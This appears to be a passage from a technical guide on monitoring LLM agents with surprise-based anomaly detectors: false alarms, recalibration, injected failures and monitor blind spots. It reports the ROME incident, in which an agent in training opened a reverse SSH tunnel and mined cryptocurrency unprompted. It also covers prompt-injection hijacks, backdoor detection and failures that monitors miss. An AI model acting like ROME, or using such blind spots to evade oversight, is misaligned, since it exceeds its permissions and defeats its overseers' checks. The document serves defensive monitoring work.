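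Hard negatives should be an even greater problem for monitors built without labeled data. The trained detectors were trained on hard negatives labeled as harmless, and the one that used tool counts still flagged them more than three times as often as ordinary sessions. A one-class monitor can learn to accept unusual sessions if its baseline includes enough of them, but it has no examples of attacks from which to learn how attacks differ from harmless unusual sessions.

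A one-class monitor may still do better on a kind of failure missing from the labelled data, or if it uses better measurements. Training on labelled data also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Zavrak cites a detector that was trained on labelled synthetic traces and flagged 66.7% of benign data.

Whatever score a monitor uses, its false-alarm rate and the base rate of failures limit its precision, the share of alarms that are real. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a 2% base rate, precision can't exceed 29%, even if the monitor catches every failure. At a 0.1% base rate, the maximum is 2%. The shop can calculate this maximum before it has any labelled failures, provided it can estimate the base rate.

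### Reviewers' time

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a person needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute session with a voice agent. At 7 minutes each, checking the refund agent's 508 daily alarms would take 59 hours, a day's work for seven or eight people. At a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, checking the 16 alarms would take about two hours. A refund session with four calls may be quicker to check than a phone conversation, but even at 2 minutes each, 508 alarms would take 17 hours.

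Working out what went wrong takes longer. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a project in which experts spent about 85 hours finding the decisive error in 184 failed sessions, or about 28 minutes each. At that rate, diagnosing the shop's eight true alarms would add nearly four hours of work a day.

At the largest scale, people review only a tiny fraction of the alarms. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and after automated filtering, people review about 50 of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. The search flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review, and Anthropic used its own models to help work out what had happened.

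Automated filtering saves time but can discard real failures. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that decided which security alerts an analyst should see. The model cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about 3, but also closed a third to a half of the alerts that showed a real attack. The share of attacks that produced at least one alert for the analyst fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. An operator who adds such a filter should therefore measure the recall of the monitor and the filter together.

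### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators should state the base rate used to calculate each precision figure. The true rate is usually uncertain. If the shop audited 3,000 random sessions and found three bad ones, the 95% interval for the base rate would run from about 0.02% to 0.3%. With 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, precision could then be from 0.3% to 4.5%, so the shop should report precision at several base rates.

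The evaluation should also describe the mix of healthy sessions and give a separate false-alarm rate for each kind, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend. A reader who handles more product recalls or warranty claims than the shop could then recalculate the precision. The evaluation should also report recall separately for each kind of failure. A simple classifier that Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested caught 88% of the hijacks that lasted to the end of the session, but only 8% of those from which the agent recovered after one or two steps.

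To judge whether it can handle the alarms, a team needs to know how many it gets per 1,000 sessions and how long each takes to review. The refund agent's monitor raises 51 alarms per 1,000 sessions, and about one of them is true. Reviewing all 51 at 7 minutes each takes about six hours. If the shop has one reviewer with two hours a day for alarms, that reviewer can check 17 of the 508 raised daily. A random selection of 17 would include a real failure about one day in four.

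## Recalibrating when the model, the tools or the tasks change

The estimate of 508 alarms a day assumes that the refund agent keeps behaving as it did when the shop built its baseline. Suppose the shop switches to a new model version that repeats 30% of order searches to check the order before paying. The old transition table still assigns 6.64 bits of surprise to a repeated search, so a single-step alarm set at 6 bits would go off after 30% of order searches instead of 1%, even though nothing has gone wrong.

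Recalibration means resetting the alarm limit, refitting the baseline, or both. Refitting stops these alarms because a step with a probability of 30% scores only 1.74 bits. But that score is below the CUSUM allowance of 3 bits, so an agent stuck repeating the search would no longer raise the total. To detect that loop, the shop would need a table that bases each call's probability on the previous two calls, and even that would help only if the new version rarely searches a third time in a row.

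### How each change shows up in the alarms

| Change | Likely pattern in the alarms |
|---|---|
| New model version | A jump on the day of the switch, across most tools and types of complaint |
| Higher temperature | More alarms spread thinly over many steps, because healthy sessions vary more |
| New prompt | A jump at the steps that the edited instruction covers |
| New or altered tool | Extra alarms mostly in sessions that use the tool |
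| Different task mix | More alarms overall, but a steady rate within each type of complaint |
| Different users | Higher scores for text, with little change in the order of calls |

These patterns are easier to interpret if the shop makes one change at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, ranks changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest case. It also warns that providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it, and that error and latency monitors don't detect the effects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning the model version where the provider allows it, and rerunning a few fixed test cases that would reveal a change in behaviour.

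A sudden drop in alarms is also worth checking. If a new version writes shorter, more uniform replies, every score may fall, and failures that used to trigger an alarm may no longer do so. *MOSS* (2026), a monitor for search and recommendation systems, sends an alert when its quality score suddenly improves, because in a stable system the cause is more likely to be faulty data than better results.

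### A new model

Dubey calibrated a monitor on an agent running Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy sessions. A shop with 10,000 healthy sessions a day would get about 7,500 false alarms. Recalibrating on the Llama agent's own sessions raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the failures were detectable and the old calibration had caused the poor result.

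A higher alarm limit would have reduced the false alarms but left the AUROC at 0.527, so the baseline had to be refitted. Dubey also moved a monitor from Qwen2.5 7B to the 3B version and again got a result near chance. That case is less clear because recalibration reached only 0.556, and the smaller model's failures may have been hard to detect.

Detectors trained on labelled data can also fail when the model changes. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, used 1,198 sessions from six models to train and test classifiers. Half the sessions contained simulated backdoors (hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off). The classifiers were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2% accurate on the others, where guessing would give 50%. Timing measurements differed most between models. Each model ran on different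 servers, which may explain part of that difference, so a change of hosting provider could also make a baseline that uses timing inaccurate.

Training on all six models together gave 89.8%, and adding the model's name as an input raised this only to 90.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from having examples from every model, and a team won't have examples from a new version on the day it is released.

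The order of tool calls seems to transfer better. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) trained failure predictors whose inputs included how surprising each session's sequence of actions was. They tested four models on the same customer-service tasks. The predictors' average AUROC was 0.877 on the model they were built for and 0.786 on other models. For the retail tasks, it fell from 0.749 to 0.681. A table of transitions from one model's retail sessions covered 97% of the steps in another's, so the models mostly made the same moves with different frequencies.

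In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a detector that reads text also performed almost as well on an agent model left out of training (F1 score of 0.767) as in the ordinary test (0.793). Both this detector and the predictors by Cho and colleagues learned from labelled failures, so a one-class monitor may not transfer as well.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the strictest response to a new model version, which is to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and recent traces, and reinstate the agent only after a new baseline passes validation. A shop that can choose when to switch can avoid most of the downtime by first running the new version on old complaints in a test copy of its systems.

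### A different temperature

Matching the baseline to the temperature may not be enough. Dubey ran agents at a temperature of 0.9 and fitted the monitor to healthy sessions at that temperature, but it still flagged 36% of healthy sessions. The experiment had only 55 sessions, including failures, so an imprecise alarm limit may explain part of that rate. In another of Dubey's comparisons, the monitor flagged healthy sessions at about the same rate at temperatures of 0.2 (11 of 63) and 0.9 (6 of 38). But recall fell from 54% to 40%, so the higher temperature made failures harder to distinguish from normal variation.

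Naagarajan and Streif found a much smaller effect with their activation monitor. When they switched an airline agent from always choosing the most probable word to sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old baseline. A new baseline raised it to 0.814. Only 41 of the 150 sessions at the new temperature succeeded, so differences this small could be due to chance.

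### Tools that change

Many agents use tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the release histories of 515 such servers and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. Change is uneven, though. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that about 12% of entries changed within 30 days, while three quarters of the servers observed often enough to judge never changed.

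Bharti's figures cover the registry's published entries, not the tools themselves. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool starts doing something different. A server's own version number may not show this either. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools changed their behaviour, but every recorded server version stayed the same. An automatic check based on the test calls caught three of the seven changes. Three of the four it missed had only one recorded test call, so a shop should record several for each tool.

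Extra alarms after a tool change may also be correct. When Liu and colleagues gave agents modified servers, GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Refitting the baseline on such sessions without checking them would make the new mistakes count as normal.

### When the monitor doesn't know the tools

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in new traffic that use a tool from the monitor's fitting data. Abbasi and colleagues tested how it affects their detectors of hijacked agents by hiding a growing share of the 103 known tool names at test time. They kept the sessions the same, so only tool coverage changed.

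| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detector with tool counts went from best to worst. Its performance fell gradually, and at 48% coverage it had already lost its advantage over the detector that ignored tool names (0.825 against 0.830).

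Most of the damage came from the sequence model's handling of unknown tools. The model represents each tool by a list of numbers learned in training, with one extra list for any unknown tool. Training never adjusted that extra list because the training data contained no unknown tools. In a related test where every tool was new, it raised the predicted log-odds of an attack in healthy sessions by about 6.5, which multiplies the odds by almost 700. The detector with tool counts had a milder version of the fault. Its counts for such sessions were all zero, which multiplied the odds by five to seven.

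Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed the sequence model by replacing each tool name in the training data with "unknown" 20% of the time. The model could then learn the "unknown" entry from both healthy and attacked sessions. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794. With all tools known, the AUROC was 0.943, so the change did not measurably reduce performance in that case.

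If the engineers applied the same method to the refund agent's transition table and relabelled 20% of the next tools as "unknown", any new tool would score 2.3 bits instead of about 12. The first use of `track_parcel` would no longer trigger an alarm, but neither would the first use of a new tool that exports customer data.

Hiding names also doesn't solve every threshold problem. Another detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested reads the text of each step through a general-purpose encoder, so it has no untrained entry for new tools. When they left each of five fields of work out of training in turn, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three fields, and its recall dropped to 35% and 62% in the other two. New tasks did much less harm when the tools stayed the same, causing no measurable change in AUROC.

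### Moving to another benchmark

When a company buys a ready-made monitor, the company's tools, tasks and style of data all differ from those the monitor was trained on. Abbasi and colleagues tested this kind of change by training detectors on AgentDrift and applying them to AgentDojo, where only 7.5% of tool calls used a tool from the training data. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than chance. The detector that used tool counts kept its old threshold and flagged 22.4% of healthy sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

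Detectors of the same kinds scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the hijacks were detectable. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but the results show that a high score on one is no evidence of performance on the other.

AlignmentCheck, the prompted model judge, was trained on neither benchmark and reached 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B. That score may make the prompt look better than it is, because Meta had already evaluated it on AgentDojo. The judge also depends on informative tool names. Its AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765 when Abbasi and colleagues hid them. Even if the judge transfers well, operators still need to set its alarm threshold using local traffic, because most of its alarms would be false at a 2% attack rate.

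### A procedure for each release

1. Keep a held-out set of healthy cases that the new agent can run again, including the customer's message and the order records as they were. Old traces show only how the old agent behaved. A 5% false-alarm budget needs at least 59 independent cases for 95% confidence.
2. Run every case several times with the new version. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements in which comparisons of single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed.
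3. Count how many cases end differently, such as in a refund instead of a refusal, and read those sessions. *RADE* (2026) uses this share as a measure of drift between versions. It doesn't register a refund of the wrong amount, so the shop should also check the amounts.
4. Fit a new baseline on the healthy runs, setting some aside for the alarm limit, and score live traffic with the old and new baselines side by side.
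5. Track tool coverage daily, and repeat a few test calls to each tool to catch changes that leave its name the same.
6. If alarms jump after the release, treat the jump as a calibration fault until staff have checked a sample. Keep fixed limits on refunds in force meanwhile, in case the failures are real.

Estimating the baseline usually takes less data than setting the alarm limit. Naagarajan and Streif found that cutting their reference set from 21 successful sessions to five hardly changed the AUROC.

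Tool coverage can stay high even when many sessions call an uncovered tool. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 daily sessions each call `track_parcel` once. With 45,000 calls a day in total, coverage is still 98.9%. But 5% of sessions now contain a step that scores about 12 bits, which could double the number of alarms.

Scoring each session against both the old and new baselines helps staff decide what to review first. Sessions that only the old baseline flags are probably normal for the new version, while sessions that both flag deserve review first. If staff read 59 random sessions that only the old baseline flagged and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such sessions are bad. With 1,500 of these extra alarms a day, up to 75 could still be bad sessions, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the release is safe.

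### Recalibrating on unlabelled traffic

Resetting the limit on incoming traffic without checking the sessions saves time. Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 unlabelled sessions from a field of work the detectors hadn't seen, choosing the limit that restored the original share of alarms. The false-alarm rate of the detector with tool counts fell from 50–72% to an average of 22–31%, but the sequence model's recall at a 2% attack rate fell to 12–27%. The new limit controlled the number of alarms but couldn't improve how the detectors ranked the sessions.

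A limit chosen this way also hides a rise in failures. If the shop always flags the top 5% of sessions, it gets 500 alarms a day whether 10 or 600 sessions fail. With 600 failures, at least 100 go unflagged.

Refitting the baseline on unlabelled traffic also risks treating failures as normal. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed sessions until these made up 30% of their reference set, the AUROC of their text monitor fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the activation monitor's barely changed (0.842 to 0.849). The activation monitor averages over steps, most of which are normal even in a failed session. The text monitor summarises each session as a whole, so the distinctive wording of a failure directly affects its average.

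### How often to update

AWS recommends a rolling baseline window that moves weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal. Sanna suggests retraining every quarter and immediately after a major model update. These schedules are rules of thumb, and a release should trigger recalibration even if none is scheduled.

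A slow rise in false alarms is another reason to update. According to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, recalibrating the scores can be enough if only the range of inputs has shifted, but the model needs retraining if the relationships between measurements have changed. For the refund agent, busier servers that slow every search would shift only the range of inputs, while a new rule requiring a policy lookup before every refund would change the relationships between measurements.

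Frequent updates can build a slow deterioration into the baseline. Suppose repeats follow 1% of order searches at first, and a worsening fault increases that share by a tenth every week. No single week's increase looks alarming, but after 26 weeks the share is 12%. With weekly refitting, the surprise of a repeat falls from 6.64 bits to 3.07. Each repeat then adds only 0.07 bits to the CUSUM total, so a loop that used to trigger an alarm on the third repeat would need almost 150 repeats.

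Even a fixed baseline can miss slow change. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and monitored the errors of a model that predicted the next reading. The monitors almost never raised an alarm in the 700 steps that followed if the drift was below a certain rate, but almost always did if it was slightly faster. A baseline that moved with the drift would presumably have done worse. The robots are only an analogy for language-model agents.

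*MOSS* addresses this with two windows. It compares each new run with the past 7 days to catch sudden changes, and compares those 7 days with the past 30 to catch gradual ones. If a fault grows over half a year, the 30-day baseline would shift along with it, so the shop should also keep the original baseline and compare recent runs with it every few months. In the example, that comparison would show repeated searches at 12 times their original rate.

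Another safeguard is to keep suspicious sessions out of the update. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes excluding flagged events until someone resolves them, then returning the harmless ones to the baseline and keeping the malicious ones as labelled examples. The method can't exclude failures that the monitor missed, and it requires enough reviewers to resolve the alarms. If nobody resolves them, each update removes the highest-scoring healthy sessions and sets a lower alarm threshold based on the rest. With a false-alarm target of 5% and otherwise unchanged traffic, the rate would rise to 9.8% after one update and 14.3% after two.

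The shop's reviewer can check only 17 of the 508 daily alarms. If the reviewer picks them at random, the engineers can return the harmless sessions to the baseline and count each about 30 times, so that they also represent the harmless sessions that went unreviewed.

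## Failures that surprise monitors detect

Recalibration keeps false alarms down, but that doesn't show that the monitor detects failures, since a monitor that never goes off has none either. To learn what a monitor catches, the shop needs sessions that it knows went wrong, preferably ones where it knows when the failure began. Real failures seldom come with that information, so researchers usually create failures themselves.

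### Inserting failures at known steps

Testers usually start with a task that the agent can complete, then run it again, tamper with one step and let the agent continue. For the refund agent, they could make `issue_refund` always return an error, or make `search_orders` return "please try again" for every query. They set the alarm limit from the false-alarm budget before testing and do not change it during the test.

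The tester then measures recall and delay (the number of steps from the onset to the alarm). An alarm before the onset is a false alarm, even if the session fails later. Delay needs to be read together with recall because it covers only the failures the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only the most blatant failures can have a very short delay. Small tests also give imprecise estimates. If the monitor flags 15 of 20 inserted loops, its measured recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%.

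An inserted fault doesn't always cause a failure. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) inserted four kinds of fault into retail and airline customer-service sessions, using only cases the agent had already solved without a fault. The fault took effect in all but two of 1,191 sessions. When the tool returned a flight date that was too early, the agents relied on it in all 149 sessions in the main analysis. When it returned the wrong type of payment, they relied on it in only 59% of 150 sessions. The fault did no harm in the other 41%, so a tester who counted those sessions as failures would wrongly mark the monitor down for not raising an alarm.

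The step where the tester inserts the fault may not be the onset either. In another of these tests, the tool falsely reported that it had changed a booking. Some agents reread the booking before they told the customer anything, while others announced the change straight away. The session goes wrong when the agent relies on the false report, so a delay counted from the insertion would be too long.

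Each altered session also needs a clean version for comparison. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of model judges, found that one judge flagged 45% of the silent faults but also 33% of the clean runs. A smaller judge flagged all 100 clean runs, so its recall was uninformative. A surprise monitor's recall can be uninformative too if the tester inserts faults into tasks that already looked odd.

### Loops, tool errors and sudden changes of goal

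Dubey inserted failures into live agent runs and confirmed the step at which each one took effect. In Dubey's plotted example runs, the healthy score stays around a hundredth of the limit, and every type of inserted failure sets off the alarm one step after it takes effect. These are single runs, however, and recall varies much more across nine datasets.

Loops were among the easiest failures to catch, with recall between 48% and 100%. A healthy agent usually learns something from a step and moves on, so a network trained on healthy sessions predicts a change. In a loop the same text comes back, so the prediction is wrong at each repeat. Loops also make the session longer, so a simple step count might catch many of them too.

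Loops should be harder to detect where repetition is normal, as it was for the coding agents in IDE-Bench. An agent that rewords its query at every attempt would also give the monitor less repetition to measure.

In a tool cascade, one tool's failure leads to others because the agent retries the call or makes other calls that depend on the missing result. The error flag, the output length and often the latency change at the same time and stay abnormal. Recall for cascades was at least 55% in seven datasets but only 17% in the other two.

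Whether the monitor detects the refund agent's failure can depend on what the agent does next. About 1% of healthy refund calls return an error, so an error scores 6.64 bits. With the earlier allowance of 3 bits and limit of 10, three errors in a row set off the alarm, even if the monitor ignores how unusual the retries are. But if the agent gives up after one error and emails the customer that the refund is on its way, the error adds only 3.64 bits, too little to set off the alarm, even though the customer is worse off.

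Recall for sudden goal changes was 66% to 86% in four of the five datasets that contained them. For example, a hidden instruction in a customer's message might make the refund agent start writing advertisements. The words in its output would change at once, and the tools it calls might change too. A forecaster that relies mostly on the previous step might register high surprise only at the switch, since the second advertisement resembles the first. Dubey's later measurements include the similarity between each step and the original task, which would stay low for as long as the agent pursued the wrong goal. However, this kind of monitor mostly misses goals that shift gradually.

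### Why recall varies so much between datasets

A surprise monitor detects fewer failures when an agent's sessions end sooner after the failure begins. The best evidence comes from two datasets in which Dubey used the same research tasks, tools and inserted failures but different models. Recall was 57% with Qwen2.5 and 38% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The failing Gemini sessions had a median of four steps left after the failure began, compared with eight for Qwen. Among sessions with similar numbers of steps left, recall was 56% and 53%, so nearly all of the gap came from how soon the sessions ended.

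Chance adds to the spread in recall. The Gemini dataset has 65 failures, so an even split among four types would give about 16 each. A recall of 8 out of 16 has a 95% interval from 25% to 75%. Chance could therefore explain much of the range for loops, but it's very unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 17% and 100%.

Some of the recall may also have come from exceeding the false-alarm budget. In Dubey's comparison of temperatures, for example, the monitor flagged about 17% of healthy sessions. Testers should measure the false-alarm rate again on fresh healthy sessions and report it with the recall.

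### Why natural failures are harder

Testers tend to insert faults that are easy to produce and verify. Most of these change the agent's calls, its timing or the subject of its text, which are the things a surprise monitor measures. Failures that occur without an inserted fault often change none of them.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 published failures of multi-agent systems. Most of the faults began early, as bad decisions or invented facts about the state of the task, and often before the step that human labellers had called decisive. AI tools did much of the tracing, so the exact steps are uncertain. If the pattern is right, detection delays measured from human labels are too short. An early onset should help CUSUM by giving it more steps to add up, but only if some of those steps look unusual.

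Dubey also collected 30 sessions without inserting failures. Eleven failed anyway, none through a loop or a tool cascade. Seven agents stopped without answering, three made up a count, and one gave an answer that its sources didn't support. The monitor's AUROC on these sessions was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is no better than chance. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the monitor wasn't calibrated for the temperature the agents ran at. Still, the results on inserted failures gave no reason to expect an AUROC this low.

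A real tool error may not cause the series of errors that a test would produce. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an incident in a working agent system, in which a logging bug saved a web server's error page among the stored data. The model that read this data wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. A monitor that looks for a run of errors would have found few in this incident.

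Natural failures aren't harder than inserted ones for every method. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well language models find the cause of faults in data pipelines, using both inserted faults and ten real incidents. Almost all the real incidents were silent logic errors. GPT-5 named the right cause in 70% of attempts on the real incidents and 43% on the inserted faults; GPT-5 mini did so in 45% and 19%. Ten incidents are weak evidence, and the models were told at the start that something was wrong. But the comparison suggests that silent failures are mainly a problem for monitors that track the form of a session rather than its content.

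### Unsafe sessions in ATBench

A benchmark that someone else built tests a monitor better than failures its own developers created. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 sessions averaging nine turns, and 497 of them are unsafe. Language models wrote the sessions from plans that specified the danger, the agent's mistake and the harm. The labels apply to whole sessions, so the benchmark can't measure how long a monitor takes to detect a failure. Dubey used the 604 sessions that had at least four steps.

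The monitor's overall recall of 31% covers large differences between types of failure:

| Failure | What the agent does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged action | Takes a risky step, such as spending money or changing files, without consent or safeguards | 51% |
| Unchecked tool output | Trusts a wrong or harmful result | 47% |
| Inaccurate information | Tells the user something false or unverified | 4% |

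Dubey concludes that the monitor detects problems in an agent's actions but not in its statements. The rates for risky actions and false statements fit this conclusion. The 47% rate for trusting bad results is harder to explain, because trusting a bad result looks much like using a good one. The monitor may be reacting to the result itself. Li and colleagues wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, and some of the safe versions omit the danger. A monitor could therefore score well by detecting the planted material, whether or not it misled the agent.

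The categories are also hard to tell apart. When three people independently labelled 50 of the unsafe sessions, they chose the published failure type 67% of the time. The difference between 51% and 47% therefore means little, but mislabelling can't explain a figure as low as 4%.

Adding up surprise over several steps seems to have been essential here. A memoryless version of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.457 on the same sessions, compared with 0.779 for the echo-state monitor.

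Model judges caught far more of the unsafe sessions but raised many more false alarms. GPT-5.4, which had the highest F1 score of the models Li and colleagues tested, caught 87%. Its precision of 68.5% implies it also flagged about 40% of the safe sessions. An alarm from GPT-5.4 roughly doubles the odds that a session is unsafe, while an alarm from Dubey's monitor multiplies them by about six, if the monitor kept to its 5% limit on false alarms. The monitor's low recall alone makes it look worse than it is, although the two results cover different subsets of the benchmark and newer models than GPT-5.4 may well do better.

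### Learned rules in TraceAegis

Some detectors have much higher reported recall than Dubey's. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from healthy sessions, but it learns rules instead of a forecast.

The program reads the tool calls from a network gateway and works out which tools must come before others and which can run in either order. It then cuts each session into short units. In one example, a clinic's agent reads a patient's symptoms, looks up suitable departments, and fetches checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The program makes one unit per department, so the order of the two no longer matters. A language model then summarises similar units in a single rule, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

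A new session has to pass two checks. The sequence check flags any unit that never occurred in the healthy record. If the session passes, a language model performs the condition check by judging whether the details fit the rule.

The condition check could catch the refund agent issuing a refund too long after delivery, which a transition table can't. The healthy record contains many direct refunds, so a refund for a kettle delivered 50 days ago would pass the sequence check, but it would fail the condition check if the learned rule mentioned the delivery date. The sequence check is cruder than a transition table because it would flag the first harmless use of `track_parcel` and has no limit the shop could raise. It is also easier to corrupt, because a single customer export in the healthy record would make that sequence acceptable afterwards.

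Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests. For each agent, they made 150 abnormal sessions that mostly had unfamiliar sequences, and 150 with familiar sequences but mismatched details, such as a patient with back pain sent to psychiatry. With the best language model for each agent, the system caught 96% of the abnormal clinic sessions and 93% of the abnormal purchasing sessions. The published accuracy figures imply false-alarm rates of about 3% and 6%, respectively.

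For purchasing, the system caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of five language models, but it caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 mismatches, depending on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, it caught 130 mismatches when it used the learned rules and only 13 without them.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested the system on attacks by a company's own security testers, who targeted an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. The agent normally works through five stages in a fixed order. In one attack, hidden content in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The system caught 132 of 140 altered sessions, or 94%. That figure measures only recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have raised.

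### Labelled errors in TrajAD

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a model on labelled mistakes instead of using the one-class approach. They took about 32,000 good sessions from 13 kinds of task and made a faulty copy of each by changing the reasoning or the action at one step, inserting a pointless detour, or having the agent continue after the task was finished or had become impossible. A language model then wrote the rest of the session so that it followed from the error. Because they chose the faulty step, they did not have to label it by hand. People who checked 500 of the copies agreed with the marked step 94.5% of the time.

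Training on these pairs raised the recall of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 69% to 82%, with a precision of 83%. The model improved more at locating errors, naming the exact step and giving a roughly matching description in 54% of cases, up from 6%. Operators need that information to rewind a session to just before the mistake, and a surprise score provides it only indirectly.

The model could also detect errors in tasks it hadn't been trained on. When simulated household tasks were left out of the training data, its F1 score on them was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when they were included. The share of errors it located fell from 53% to 38%. However, the same procedure generated the errors in both the training and the test data, so the model could have learned to recognize that procedure's errors.

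| Monitor | Learns from | Tested on | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Healthy sessions | Unsafe sessions in ATBench | 31% | 5% (budget) |
| Liu, Ruan and colleagues | Healthy sessions | Two agents with fixed workflows | 93% to 96% | About 3% to 6% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | About 57,000 labelled sessions | Altered copies of good sessions | 82% | About 17% |

We can't use these figures to rank the three monitors, because the tests differ. The agents in the TraceAegis tests follow such strict workflows that almost any change of order is a fault, while ATBench draws on nearly 2,000 different tools. Also, half of the sessions in the TraceAegis and TrajAD tests were faulty. At the shop's base rate of 0.1%, TraceAegis's precision would be less than 3%.

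A fair comparison would run TraceAegis, TrajAD and Dubey's monitor on the same sessions. The first two return a verdict rather than a score, so the tester would first measure their false-alarm rates, then adjust the threshold of Dubey's monitor to match each rate in turn.

### The ROME incident

All of these monitors read the agent's own trace, but the first warning about ROME came from somewhere else. Teams linked to Alibaba built ROME, an agent model for coding and other multi-step work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' report, describes what happened while they trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

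Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. The traffic included probes of the internal network and what looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time.

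The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with sessions in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the developers found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that caused it. It had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. In a reverse tunnel, a machine inside the network makes the first connection and the outside machine can then use it to reach back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The agent had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its prompts contained no request for the tunnel or the mining, and its tasks didn't require them.

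Press accounts differ from the developers' report on two points. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) suggests that the agent decided more computing power and money would help it with its tasks. The developers call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning and attribute no such plan to the agent. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* states that the behaviour did not appear in the training stage, but the developers matched the traffic to training sessions. Their report says instead that the training curves weren't what alerted them.

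The incident is a good argument for recording signals outside the agent's trace. In a trace, a mining program and a unit test can both appear as one call to a tool that runs code, which is routine for a coding agent. A monitor would have to understand the code to tell them apart, but they look quite different on the network. A record kept by separate equipment also doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. Because a model changes constantly during training, any baseline of its tool calls would soon be out of date, whereas a training server has few good reasons to contact unknown addresses at any stage.

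The firewall showed which servers the traffic came from, but the team needed the traces to connect it to the agent, and in the meantime they suspected the wrong cause. Teams that keep both external logs and traces should use the same clock for both and record which session ran on which machine.

ROME is weaker evidence for surprise monitoring in particular. The alerts were for violations of security policy, so detection relied at least partly on fixed rules, and a firewall can recognise mining traffic by its known patterns without a baseline. One incident also can't show how often the firewall raised false alarms or what it missed. The refund agent needs to reach only a handful of services, so a rule that blocks every other address would be simpler than a forecast of its network traffic, and it would stop the connection instead of reporting it.

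## Failures that surprise monitors miss

ROME's mining showed up in the network traffic, but many failures change nothing that a monitor measures. The refund agent can pay the wrong amount through an ordinary call, or stop halfway through the task and send a polite email, and its surprise scores will be similar to those in a healthy session.

### False content in a normal form

Among the failures that Dubey inserted, corrupted tool results were the hardest to detect. The monitor flagged between 0% and 20% of sessions in which a tool returned the wrong document, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 50% of sessions in which a tool returned malformed data. The monitor represented each text by its three-character sequences, and a wrong document in the same language shares many of these with the right one.

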